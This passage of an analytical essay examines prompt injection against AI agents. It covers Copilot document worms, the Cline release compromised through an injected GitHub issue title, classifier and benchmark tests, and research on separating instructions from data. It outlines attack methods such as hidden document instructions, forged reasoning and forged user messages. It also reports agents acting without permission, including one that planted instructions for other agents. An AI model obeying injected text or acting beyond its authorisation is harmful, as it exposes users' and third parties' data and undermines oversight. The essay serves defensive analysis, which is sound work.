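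Sometimes nobody in charge has accepted the risk. According to Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, workers themselves give AI tools direct access to email, cloud storage and customer databases, and 16 percent share login details and passwords with them.

A minority of organisations have held back. In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 10 percent prohibited agents and 34 percent allowed them only in experiments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that in December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for now because their default settings prioritise user experience over security. Governments have been milder. Mills (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks*, describes guidance that the US agency CISA and five allied agencies issued in May 2026. Its title, "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services", implies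 that companies will adopt agents.

Cybersecurity Insiders' survey figures don't show that banning agents leads to hidden use. It argues that bans often do, because 23 percent of respondents reported use that their IT departments didn't know about. But the shares for the five possible answers add up to 100 percent, so the respondents who reported hidden use were not the ones who reported a ban. Bans may still have that effect, but to show it, a survey would have to compare hidden use at organisations with and without a ban.

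### The normalization of deviance

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has a less flattering explanation for why companies accept the risk, which is that they have grown used to it. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses Rehberger's essay, which takes its title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage easier to treat as normal, until the seals failed on a cold morning in January 1986 and seven people died.

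Rehberger sees the same thing happening with agents. A model's output is unreliable, especially when an attacker has supplied some of the input, but companies let that output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so in Rehberger's words they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" and start to skip human checks.

A record without serious incidents is even weaker evidence of safety for agents than it was for the shuttle. The shuttle's seals faced the same hot gas on every flight, so each flight tested them to some extent. Most agents may never have faced a serious attack, and criminals have more reason to learn how to attack them as more agents gain access to valuable data.

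The older flaws also had long quiet periods. Cross-site scripting took 5 years to go from its first public description to its first mass harm, macros took 6, SQL injection 10 and email worms 12. Prompt injection is four years old. The four older flaws were chosen for their fame, so they can't show that prompt injection will do mass harm, but they do show that four years without it is no reason to be less careful.

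Some survey evidence fits Rehberger's account. In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 39 percent of respondents reported a near miss in which AI exposed or leaked sensitive data. The report's chart shows that 17 percent of all respondents had a near miss and changed nothing afterwards, which is about 44 percent of those who had one, although the report's text describes the figure as 17 percent "of those". The question covered every kind of exposure, including employees pasting secrets into a chatbot, so it doesn't measure prompt injection alone.

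Anthropic's new default for Claude Code, which removes the user's approval, fits Rehberger's warning less well. Rehberger describes companies dropping safeguards because nothing has happened yet, whereas Anthropic justified its change with a study in which human testers refused only 13.6 percent of harmful actions. The human check was already weak, for much the same reason that Office users clicked "enable".

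### The case for going ahead

Defenders of early deployment usually argue that the benefits are large, the recorded losses are small and waiting also has drawbacks.

Willison's experience supports the first point. In December 2025 Willison was still deeply sceptical of all browser agents, but used one to find a forgotten setting in an account with the internet company Cloudflare. The agent took 1 minute and 45 seconds. Willison watched it "like a hawk" and called the result a very positive experience. Few people will supervise an agent that closely for long, and doing so uses up much of the time the agent saves.

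Willison wrote that same month that no headline-grabbing case had yet caused real economic harm. He had also predicted a security disaster on the scale of Challenger for programming agents in 2026, and in August he still hoped to be proved wrong. By then, an open challenge to extract a secret from an email agent had drawn 6,000 attempts, all unsuccessful.

Surveys are more worrying. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 47 percent of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* reports that malicious or untrusted input had manipulated agents at 49.6 percent of organisations, though this figure comes from a breakdown of breaches by type and may cover only organisations that had a breach. An incident can also be trivial, and neither figure measures the financial damage. But recorded losses are probably too low, because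 32 percent of respondents to a Cybersecurity Insiders survey couldn't see what their agents did and so could have missed thefts.

The cost of waiting is the hardest part to estimate. The nearest evidence is a Cybersecurity Insiders survey in which 34 percent of respondents said their biggest barrier was business pressure to adopt AI faster than security could follow. That shows managers believe delay is expensive, perhaps because they expect competitors to get ahead, but not how much a cautious company loses. Companies deploying agents have no reliable figure for the cost of waiting or the losses from prompt injection, whereas AT&T could at least compare the price of a new network with an estimate of fraud.

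Deployers also won't bear all the losses. A company's mailbox contains its customers' contracts, job applicants' CVs and suppliers' bank details, and the people who sent them had no say in whether an agent could read them.

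## Attacks recorded against agents and tests of resistance

Few of the publicly known attacks on agents have harmed anyone. Researchers carried out most of them and either demonstrated a weakness that remains open or reported a flaw that the maker fixed before any abuse became public. In one exception, a compromised release of the programming agent Cline installed unwanted software on users' computers in February 2026.

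### Flaws repaired before known abuse

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email that later led Copilot to leak private data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customers had been victims.

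Similar flaws have kept appearing. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records a flaw in Copilot that the security company Varonis found and Microsoft patched in August 2026. In July, Willison described a flaw that Ayush Paul had found in the Claude chatbot's tool for reading web pages. In Paul's test, the chatbot revealed a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it removed the function involved.

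These assistants run on their makers' servers, so one change can protect every user at once, as MySpace's clean-up did after the Samy worm. Makers don't always protect everyone this way. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found that hidden instructions in outside emails could lead Copilot in Outlook to put internal material into a reply to the attacker. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Microsoft's fix works only if the organisation has switched on a particular setting in its mail system.

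### Word documents that pass on instructions

On 28 July 2026 Måløy disclosed a more serious problem, which Microsoft had not managed to fix. A Word document can contain instructions that a human reader doesn't see. When someone uses it as source material for a new document, Copilot may follow those instructions and also copy them into the new file. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved the financial figures in a report, and the instructions could then spread to other documents that used the report as source material.

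Måløy had told Microsoft about the attack on 6 March and gave it 144 days before publishing, instead of the usual 90. Microsoft's first fix, in early April, blocked the attack's original wording but not a new version. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the model behind Copilot in Word to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By the next day Måløy had an attack that worked on the newer GPT-5.6. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reports that Microsoft says it blocks malicious instructions "at multiple points" and advises customers to review what Copilot produces. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026) notes that Måløy's report contains no evidence of anyone using the technique against a real organisation.

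Early macro viruses also spread through Word documents that colleagues shared without suspecting anything, and they too could persist beyond the file they started in. But Microsoft's macro block does not stop the new technique, because it "needs no macros, malware, or code execution", according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*.

Concept, the macro virus of 1995, spread more easily than Måløy's instructions because opening an infected document was enough. Gridinsoft points out that merely opening or sharing a file did not trigger the instructions. They are copied only when a user drafts or edits with Copilot and Copilot reads an infected file. The user doesn't have to choose that file, because Copilot can find it while searching the user's online storage.

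A macro virus also copied its code exactly, whereas a language model may drop or garble the instructions. Suppose that people use each infected document as a source for *n* new ones, and that Copilot passes the instructions on with probability *p*. Each infected document then produces this many more, on average:

n × p

The worm dies out if each infected document produces fewer than one new carrier on average. For example, if the worm has a 40 percent chance of copying itself each time a document is reused, a memo reused twice would produce an average of 0.8 new carriers, while a standard report reused ten times would produce 4. Måløy showed that the copying works, but nobody has published the chance of copying or the number of reuses for a real office.

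IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes an earlier laboratory worm that also relied on models repeating an attacker's prompt. Måløy's version works in a product for which Microsoft has sold more than 30 million seats.

### The Cline release

Cline's maintainers used an AI bot to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker put an instruction in the title of a report, and the bot carried it out. According to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), this gave the attacker the token that Cline used to publish new versions. On 17 February 2026, the attacker published a version that also installed OpenClaw, a separate agent with full access to the computer. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before it was withdrawn.

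The title's "4,000 developer machines" is probably too high, because one person can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too. The damage was mild, but the attacker could have installed anything on those users' machines. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) describes OpenClaw as unrelated and non-malicious, and Cline says the release delivered no malicious code.

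Cline had several chances to prevent this. The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that the researcher Adnan Khan sent a last private warning on 7 February, which Cline ignored. Khan published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline's maintainers fixed it about 30 minutes later. But the token had already been stolen, and it still worked eight days later. After the bad release, Cline issued a clean version, revoked the token and changed its publishing system, according to The Hacker News (2026).

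### Why there are so few recorded incidents

In August, OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its top ten risks for applications built on language models. Practitioners' votes had determined the earlier rankings. This time OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. ReversingLabs reports that the vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter, so that one unusual year of data could not overturn practitioners' judgement.

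Practitioners again voted prompt injection the greatest risk, though it would not have made the top ten by incident count alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further and takes the low count to mean that the defences are working.

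The small number of recorded incidents doesn't show that agents resist prompt injection, because attackers may have had little reason to try it. Criminals who want a company's data can already steal passwords with a fake sign-in page, and may see no need to learn how a particular agent behaves. Attackers took about ten years to exploit SQL injection widely, and good defences did not cause that delay.

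Some of the gap may also come from how people record incidents. If an injected instruction leads an agent to leak a customer list, a database may classify the leak as disclosure of sensitive information, which is second on OWASP's list. Like the SQL injection rankings, OWASP's total includes reported flaws as well as attacks.

Interest in such attacks grew in 2026. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use against agents. Businesses were already using hidden prompts. Microsoft found more than 50, from 31 companies in 14 industries, behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one could add a lasting recommendation of the company to the memory of the user's assistant. This is closer to dishonest advertising than to theft, but it shows that people exploit the flaw for profit.

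Agents may also make attacks easier to carry out. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access while testing their hacking skills with safety filters turned off. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, apparently mistook a real software project for part of the exercise. Among other things, it posted a bug report with a hidden instruction for other programming agents. According to the institute, as quoted in Willison's log, the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, did no harm.

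### The tests of auto mode

The most detailed published tests are of auto mode, in which Claude Code uses a classifier instead of asking the user to approve actions. The classifier, a model trained to sort things into categories, blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports several studies that measure different things.

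Anthropic compared auto mode's classifier with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
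|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Keeping the human check on top of auto mode would therefore have stopped only six more commands, and 110 would have passed both checks. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, much as Office users got into the habit of clicking "enable". The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own code. In everyday use, however, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests, though most of those requests are presumably harmless.

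The researchers in that study inserted the dangerous commands themselves, so it did not involve prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 scenarios and kept them from Anthropic. Each scenario included text from an outsider, written to get the agent to do something harmful, such as leak data or commit fraud. Trajectory Labs ran every scenario ten times, making 720 attempts, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's programming agent, with Codex's own automatic review switched on.

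The zero is limited evidence for auto mode because, even with no approval checks, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in only 0.09 percent of attempts on average. Two successes in 2,160 attempts, or 720 for each of three models, would produce that figure. If so, auto mode had only about two attacks left to stop, and nearly all the resistance came from the models. The test also left out the protections in both companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of its review system shortly before Anthropic published the results.

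A third study looked harder for weaknesses in the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions and told Anthropic which ones the classifier had missed. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on those attacks and on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12 percent to 7 percent. Apollo designed the attacks to make the classifier fail, and the result depends heavily on how hard the tester tries, so 7 percent is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

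### An email challenge and a benchmark

Fernando Irarrázaval ran a public test of an email agent in 2026. He connected OpenClaw, running on the older Claude Opus 4.6, to a mailbox, gave it a file of secrets and invited anyone to extract them by email. The agent's instructions told it never to reveal secrets or run commands because of an email. About 2,000 people made roughly 6,000 attempts, and all failed. The test cost $500 in model fees, and the volume of mail led Google to suspend the agent's account.

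Strangers chose their own attacks in the challenge, which gave it an advantage over a laboratory test. But they made only about three attempts each, and someone attacking for fun may give up sooner than a criminal who expects to be paid. Willison was surprised by the result and thought it matched a real improvement in the leading models. He still would not let an agent do anything irreversible where an attacker could reach it.

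Model makers also report improvement in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", pointing to its system card. An independent test was less favorable. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, measured an attack success rate of 10 percent against the same model.

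PromptArmor added attacks to tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks were modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products and aimed at serious outcomes, including data theft and ransomware. The company tested 22 models, running each case five times. The margins of error below are at the 95 percent confidence level.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin |
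|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap, so their order could be chance, but the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Grok 4.5 is too large to be chance. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in high success rates and advertises its benchmark as having the highest, so it presumably kept the attacks that worked best. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of what an average attacker would achieve, but they are a useful check on tests that every model passes.

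PromptArmor's test and the one Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs both included GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Opus 5 resisted attacks much better in both, but attack success rates differed widely between the tests. Without any approval checks, 19.03 percent of Trajectory Labs' attacks and 33.3 percent of PromptArmor's succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Against Opus 5, the rates were close to zero in Trajectory Labs' test and 10 percent in PromptArmor's. The tests used different tasks, tools and model settings, so a success rate means little without a description of the attacks.

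Steve Wilson, who co-chairs OWASP's project on AI, told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are advancing faster than models are learning to detect them. PromptArmor's results suggest otherwise for known kinds of attack. The rate fell from 33.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and from 91.4 to 33.3 percent between two versions of Grok. Wilson could still be right about new attacks, because a benchmark can include an attack only after someone has invented it.

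The results also weaken OWASP's explanation for the shortage of incidents. Attacks succeeded in 34.9 percent of cases across the first 21 models PromptArmor tested. If strong defences were the main reason for the shortage, criminals should have been succeeding against the weaker models, and the databases should contain many such incidents. It seems more likely that few attackers have tried, or that their victims have not noticed. Companies may also keep the weakest models away from valuable data, but nobody has measured this.

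### What a score of zero means

A score of zero does not mean that the chance of success is zero. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all 720 fail is:

(1 − p)^720

Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.0042, or 0.42%

The upper bound on the success rate is 0.42 percent at 95 percent confidence, because at any higher rate the test would record no successful attacks less than one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound. At a success rate of 0.42 percent, an attacker who reached 100,000 agents would take over roughly 400 of them.

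Even this upper bound for auto mode is too low, because the 720 attempts were not independent. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and an attack that fails once will probably fail again. If all ten runs of each scenario ended the same way, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the same calculation would give an upper bound of 4.1 percent. The correct bound is somewhere between the two.

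Even if the test amounted to only 72 attempts, an agent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.83 percent attack success rate would score zero only about one time in 75, so Anthropic's models really were better at resisting these attacks. A criminal who simply copied the attacks would probably fail against those models.

The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. An adaptive attacker, who sees what fails and changes the attack, breaks that assumption. If only one wording in 10,000 works, a test of 720 different wordings has a 93 percent chance of missing every one that does. But an attacker who can try 30,000 has a 95 percent chance of finding one that works, and can then send it to everybody. The average success rate over all possible wordings is then almost useless for estimating the victims' risk, because they face an attack chosen because it works.

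Attackers can practise in this way because anyone can subscribe to Claude Code and attack their own copy, although Anthropic might notice and close the account. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attackers could beat most of the published defences they examined. In late August 2026 Johann Rehberger reported a way to bypass auto mode by misleading the agent about its surroundings rather than by injecting an instruction.

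A more useful test would give skilled attackers full knowledge of the defence and measure how long they need to find one attack that works. Finding one that worked against Microsoft's second attempt to protect Copilot in Word took about a day.

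## Where the comparison with older injection flaws fails

Microsoft's repairs to Copilot in Word blocked particular attacks but left the path from document to command open. Three months before Måløy reported the problem, David C had argued that nobody may ever close that path completely. The argument, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, has four steps:

1. A database treats instructions and data differently. An instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query.
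2. The lasting fix enforces that difference. With a parameterised query, the engine can never read the user's value as an instruction.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.
4. Prompt injection may therefore never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection.

David C says only that this is "very possible". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported the argument more strongly, saying that detecting attacks and training models to resist them are "doomed to failure". David C recommends some techniques of this kind, such as marking outside text as data, because they make attacks harder, but objects to products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

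David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler was a confused deputy because of how Tymshare had arranged its permissions, and capability tokens would have fixed it. No known change fixes a language model, so David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can call. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. However, "inherently confusable" describes only the model, and a designer can still limit the permissions of the whole agent.

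The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is too loosely worded. A model predicts the next token, but that doesn't determine what it can distinguish while doing so. A model that answers a French question in French has distinguished French from English while only predicting tokens. Training might also teach it to distinguish a user's request from an email.

### Training models to separate instructions from data

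OpenAI's researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy in 2024. It ranks the model maker's rules first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's, and puts the results of tools last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it exactly. Let B₀ be every response the model could give, and let Cᵢ be the responses that would satisfy the source at rank i. Going down the ranks, the model narrows its choice:

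Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

If a developer tells a model not to reveal a PIN and a user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the user's request. A request for short answers doesn't conflict with the developer's instruction, so the model can follow both.

Read literally, the rule would let an email add a task that nobody had forbidden, such as forwarding a file. Model makers therefore also say in their documents that tool results and web pages have no authority of their own, according to a summary in *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026).

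Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to follow the hierarchy. A second model wrote messages that contradicted the higher-ranked instructions, tried them on GPT-5-Mini and revised them, while simple programs scored the responses. Across 16 tests, GPT-5-Mini followed the hierarchy in 94.1 percent of cases, up from 84.1 percent. Against people who adapted their attacks, the rate rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. Failures against these attackers therefore fell by about two thirds, to roughly one case in eight.

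StruQ, short for "structured queries", copies the parameterised query more directly. It puts instructions and outside data in separate sections, divided by special tokens. It strips these tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge them, and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data section. Its successor, SecAlign, uses pairs of responses to text that contains an injected instruction, and trains the model to prefer the response that follows the user over the one that follows the injection.

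Practice doesn't help an attacker get past a parameterised query, but it can help against SecAlign. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tested SecAlign on Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. SecAlign cut the success rate of a standard set of fixed attacks from 23.1 to 2.1 percent. They then trained another model to write attacks against each version. The best attacks succeeded 99 percent of the time against ordinary Llama and 82 percent of the time against the SecAlign version.

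SecAlign also had a side effect. When prompts for school mathematics problems included one worked example, the model often answered the example instead of the question, and its score fell to 2 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for ordinary Llama. In another test, the model was writing a Thai recipe when the user asked why one shouldn't give a mouse a cookie, and it replied, "Now, let's get back to cooking." Shilov and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, concede that more varied training data might prevent such failures. But the failures suggest that the model had partly learned to favour the earliest instruction rather than to distinguish instructions by who wrote them.

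### How models identify who is speaking

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for why trained separation is fragile. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and markers identify that text as the model's own. The researchers first placed imitation reasoning in a user's message, after a request that the model would normally refuse. These forgeries succeeded about 60 percent of the time against six models that had resisted nearly all ordinary attempts. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60 percent compared with 63 percent).

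They then had a model rephrase each forgery, keeping its argument but removing the style of the target model's reasoning. The average success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. In these tests the attacker was the user of a chatbot, so the figures don't show how often text hidden in an email would take over an agent. In a separate test, agents summarised a web page containing a command to upload a file of secrets. Most models followed an ordinary injected command no more than 2 percent of the time, but adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56 to 70 percent.

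To find out how the models represented each speaker, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for different roles. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers next marked real users' messages as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still assigned those messages a 76 to 88 percent probability of coming from the user.

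The same measurement predicted whether attacks on an agent would succeed. The researchers put one command in 212 framings, some of which stated that the text came from the user, and made 1,000 attempts. The attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the command registered least strongly as the user's and 70 percent when it registered most strongly.

David C's third premise is therefore not quite right, because these models do represent who is speaking. But they rely too little on markers that only the software can write and heavily on cues that an attacker can copy. It is as if Office used a file's writing style, rather than the Mark of the Web, to determine whether the file came from the internet.

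The classifier results cover four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may identify speakers better. The agent result is a correlation, so some framings could have been more persuasive for other reasons. Ye and colleagues conclude that models which resist injections have mostly memorised known attacks. Their tests show that memorisation happens but can't show how much of the newest models' resistance it explains.

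### Building the difference into the model

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that training alone can't guarantee separation. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "send" gets the same list whether it comes from the user or a stranger. Later processing adds context. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the resulting representations and has to say whether its source is trusted. If both sources are equally likely, the observer's lowest possible error rate is:

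error = ½ × (1 − D)

D measures how much the two sources' representations differ, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. At D = 0.98, even the best possible observer would misidentify the source 1 percent of the time. The paper concludes that no defence that works only inside such a model can guarantee that privileged decisions, such as whether to use a tool, never depend on how someone encodes a message.

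The overlap is obvious in the raw tokens, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the later stages, where the model has taken context into account. The result also rules out only a perfect guarantee, and a very rare failure might be tolerable. It doesn't apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately or that have a program outside the model authorise actions. The proof therefore supports a narrower claim than David C's: this kind of model can't be made perfectly safe from within, but a different design might be.

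Shilov and colleagues tried a change of design. A model's attention heads determine how much each earlier token influences the next step. In *Heads of Security*, the agent's software labels every token as trusted or untrusted, and each head learns how far to turn down the untrusted ones. It multiplies a token's weight by a number between 0 and 1, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a user's request and an injected command start with equal weight, and the head multiplies them by 1 and 0.01, the user's share becomes:

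1 ÷ (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99

An attacker can't forge the label by imitating the user, because the label isn't in the text. With this defence, the best trained attack succeeded 1 percent of the time against Llama and 10 percent of the time against a smaller OpenAI model. Without it, the OpenAI model had failed 97 percent of the time.

But the model still has to receive the untrusted text to summarise it. Attackers with full access to the smaller model's inner workings could still break the defence in half of the test cases, using about three times as much computing. In one set of agent tasks, Llama completed 18.3 percent of the work with the defence, compared with 33.7 percent without it.

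These results make David C's conclusion reasonable for current models, but they don't show that it will hold for future ones. In their drive-through essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan say nobody knows whether a model that takes commands and outside text through one channel can ever be immune to prompt injection.

### Macros and attachments took another route

Even if all four steps are right, they have little bearing on macros and email attachments, which David C doesn't discuss. Microsoft contained both with rules about origin, file type and permission, rather than by telling good content from bad. Prompt injection may therefore still be possible to contain, even though language models have no equivalent of a parameterised query.

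When an agent's software fetches an email, it can easily label the email's tokens as external, and the Heads of Security design already uses such labels. Deciding what to do with the labelled text is harder. Office can block the macro in an invoice and still show the reader the invoice, but the text that might carry an attack on an agent is often the text that the user wants the agent to act on.

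*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document that contains a request to send a completed report to a certain address. If the user wants a summary, the agent should only mention the request. If the user told it to carry out the document's instructions, it should send the report. The sentence and its source are the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from them alone whether the sentence is an attack. A programming agent that installs software has the same problem, since the installation instructions usually come from someone else's website.

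*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data is the wrong aim for agents that must act on claims from outside. In the paper's example, an email requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. That claim may be false, and the email can mislead the agent without containing any instruction to it. An agent that ignored all outside claims would also refuse genuine refunds.

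They support this with a simple proof. If a genuine approval and a forged one look identical to the agent, even after every check it can make, it must act with the same probability *p* in both cases. It therefore pays a share *p* of the forged claims and blocks a share 1 − *p* of the genuine ones, so the two error rates always add up to 1. For example, an agent that pays 90 percent of genuine claims of this kind also pays 90 percent of the forgeries.

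The proof applies only to cases the agent can't check. If the agent can look up the approval in the finance system, it can tell the two cases apart. A human clerk who had only the email would face the same choice, so the problem comes from the job as much as from language models.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested whether models act without the user's permission. The user asked only for a summary of some emails, and the emails invited the assistant to reply. Ordinary Llama replied about half the time. The SecAlign version replied more than 85 percent of the time, so training it to ignore injected instructions had not taught it what the user had authorised. In another test, a model repeatedly rewrote emails to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 reply without permission. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of scenarios, most often by forging an earlier message from the user inside the email. A rule based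 on origin would have caught those forgeries, but it would also have rejected a genuine user message forwarded by a colleague.

Clear permissions did help. The researchers wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague asked the agent to do one permitted task and to send an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65 percent of cases. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12 percent, and two other models stopped sending the message entirely. The test had no attacker, so some of what looks like weakness against prompt injection may come from vague instructions.

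Blocking by origin would therefore reduce agents' usefulness more than it reduced Office's, and it would still miss some attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can corrupt an agent's actions even if the agent never follows an outside instruction. For example, an agent told to pay a supplier could copy a fraudster's account number from an invoice.

### Other differences, in both directions

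**Permissions.** Brodt and colleagues note that SQL injection usually affects only a database, whereas prompt injection can reach anything the application has permission to use. That makes agents more dangerous than most vulnerable websites, but not obviously more so than macros, which could do nearly anything their user could. Whoever sets up an agent also chooses its permissions.

**Ordinary language.** An attacker needs no programming skill to write an email, and a filter has no telltale apostrophe to look for. Damianakis and Psounis calculate how many different texts of 50 tokens an attacker could write with a vocabulary of 100,000:

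(10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

Nobody could test all of those texts, but we can conclude little from their number alone, because nearly all of them are gibberish and, according to the paper, real attacks mostly combine a few familiar techniques. The number of possible macros is also unlimited, and Microsoft contained them without reading them.

**Unpredictable behaviour.** A database responds to the same query in the same way every time, but a language model may obey an injected instruction once and ignore it the next time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT that worked in half of its tests. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends three such emails has this chance of at least one success:

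1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Because an agent's behavior is unpredictable, a defender also can't confirm a repair with a single test, as a programmer can with a SQL query. The unpredictability does give the defender one advantage. David C expects attackers to need several tries, and their failed attempts may show up in the agent's records.

**Central updates.** In December 2025, OpenAI gave the agent in Atlas a newly trained model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the agent then recognised the planted resignation letter and asked the user what to do. SQL injection persisted on neglected websites because someone had to find and rewrite the old code, which this update did not require. Central updates are the clearest advantage agents have over the older technologies, but an attacker may still get around a new fix the next day. People who run a model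 on their own computers still have to update it themselves.

Newer language models resist attacks that fooled older ones, as test scores show, whereas SQL databases never got better at recognizing malicious input. OpenAI says that early models would often follow a bare instruction planted in a Wikipedia article. As models improved, attackers began adding a plausible story, such as a follow-up to a meeting, and filters usually miss these more developed attacks. Greater ability can also help an attacker. Chang and colleagues point out that a model may understand a message in a language or code that the filter in front of it can't read.

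### Windows 95 and the deceived employee

Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* compares agents with Windows 95, which let any program change any file. Thousands of programs depended on that freedom, so Microsoft couldn't remove it. Microsoft and the antivirus companies blocked one attack technique after another instead. When scanners began checking whether program files had grown, for instance, the Chernobyl virus hid its code in unused gaps inside the files.

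The comparison captures the commercial pressure well, since buyers wanted the same openness that attackers used, but it is less useful as a guide to fixing the problem. The essay describes Windows NT as Microsoft's answer, but Microsoft released NT in 1993, before Windows 95. The earlier date strengthens the essay's caveat that engineers in 1995 already knew how to build a more secure operating system, while nobody yet knows how to build a secure general-purpose agent. A new operating system also didn't solve the macro problem. Windows XP brought the NT design to home users in 2001, but Office still gave users the option to run macros from the internet for another 21 years.

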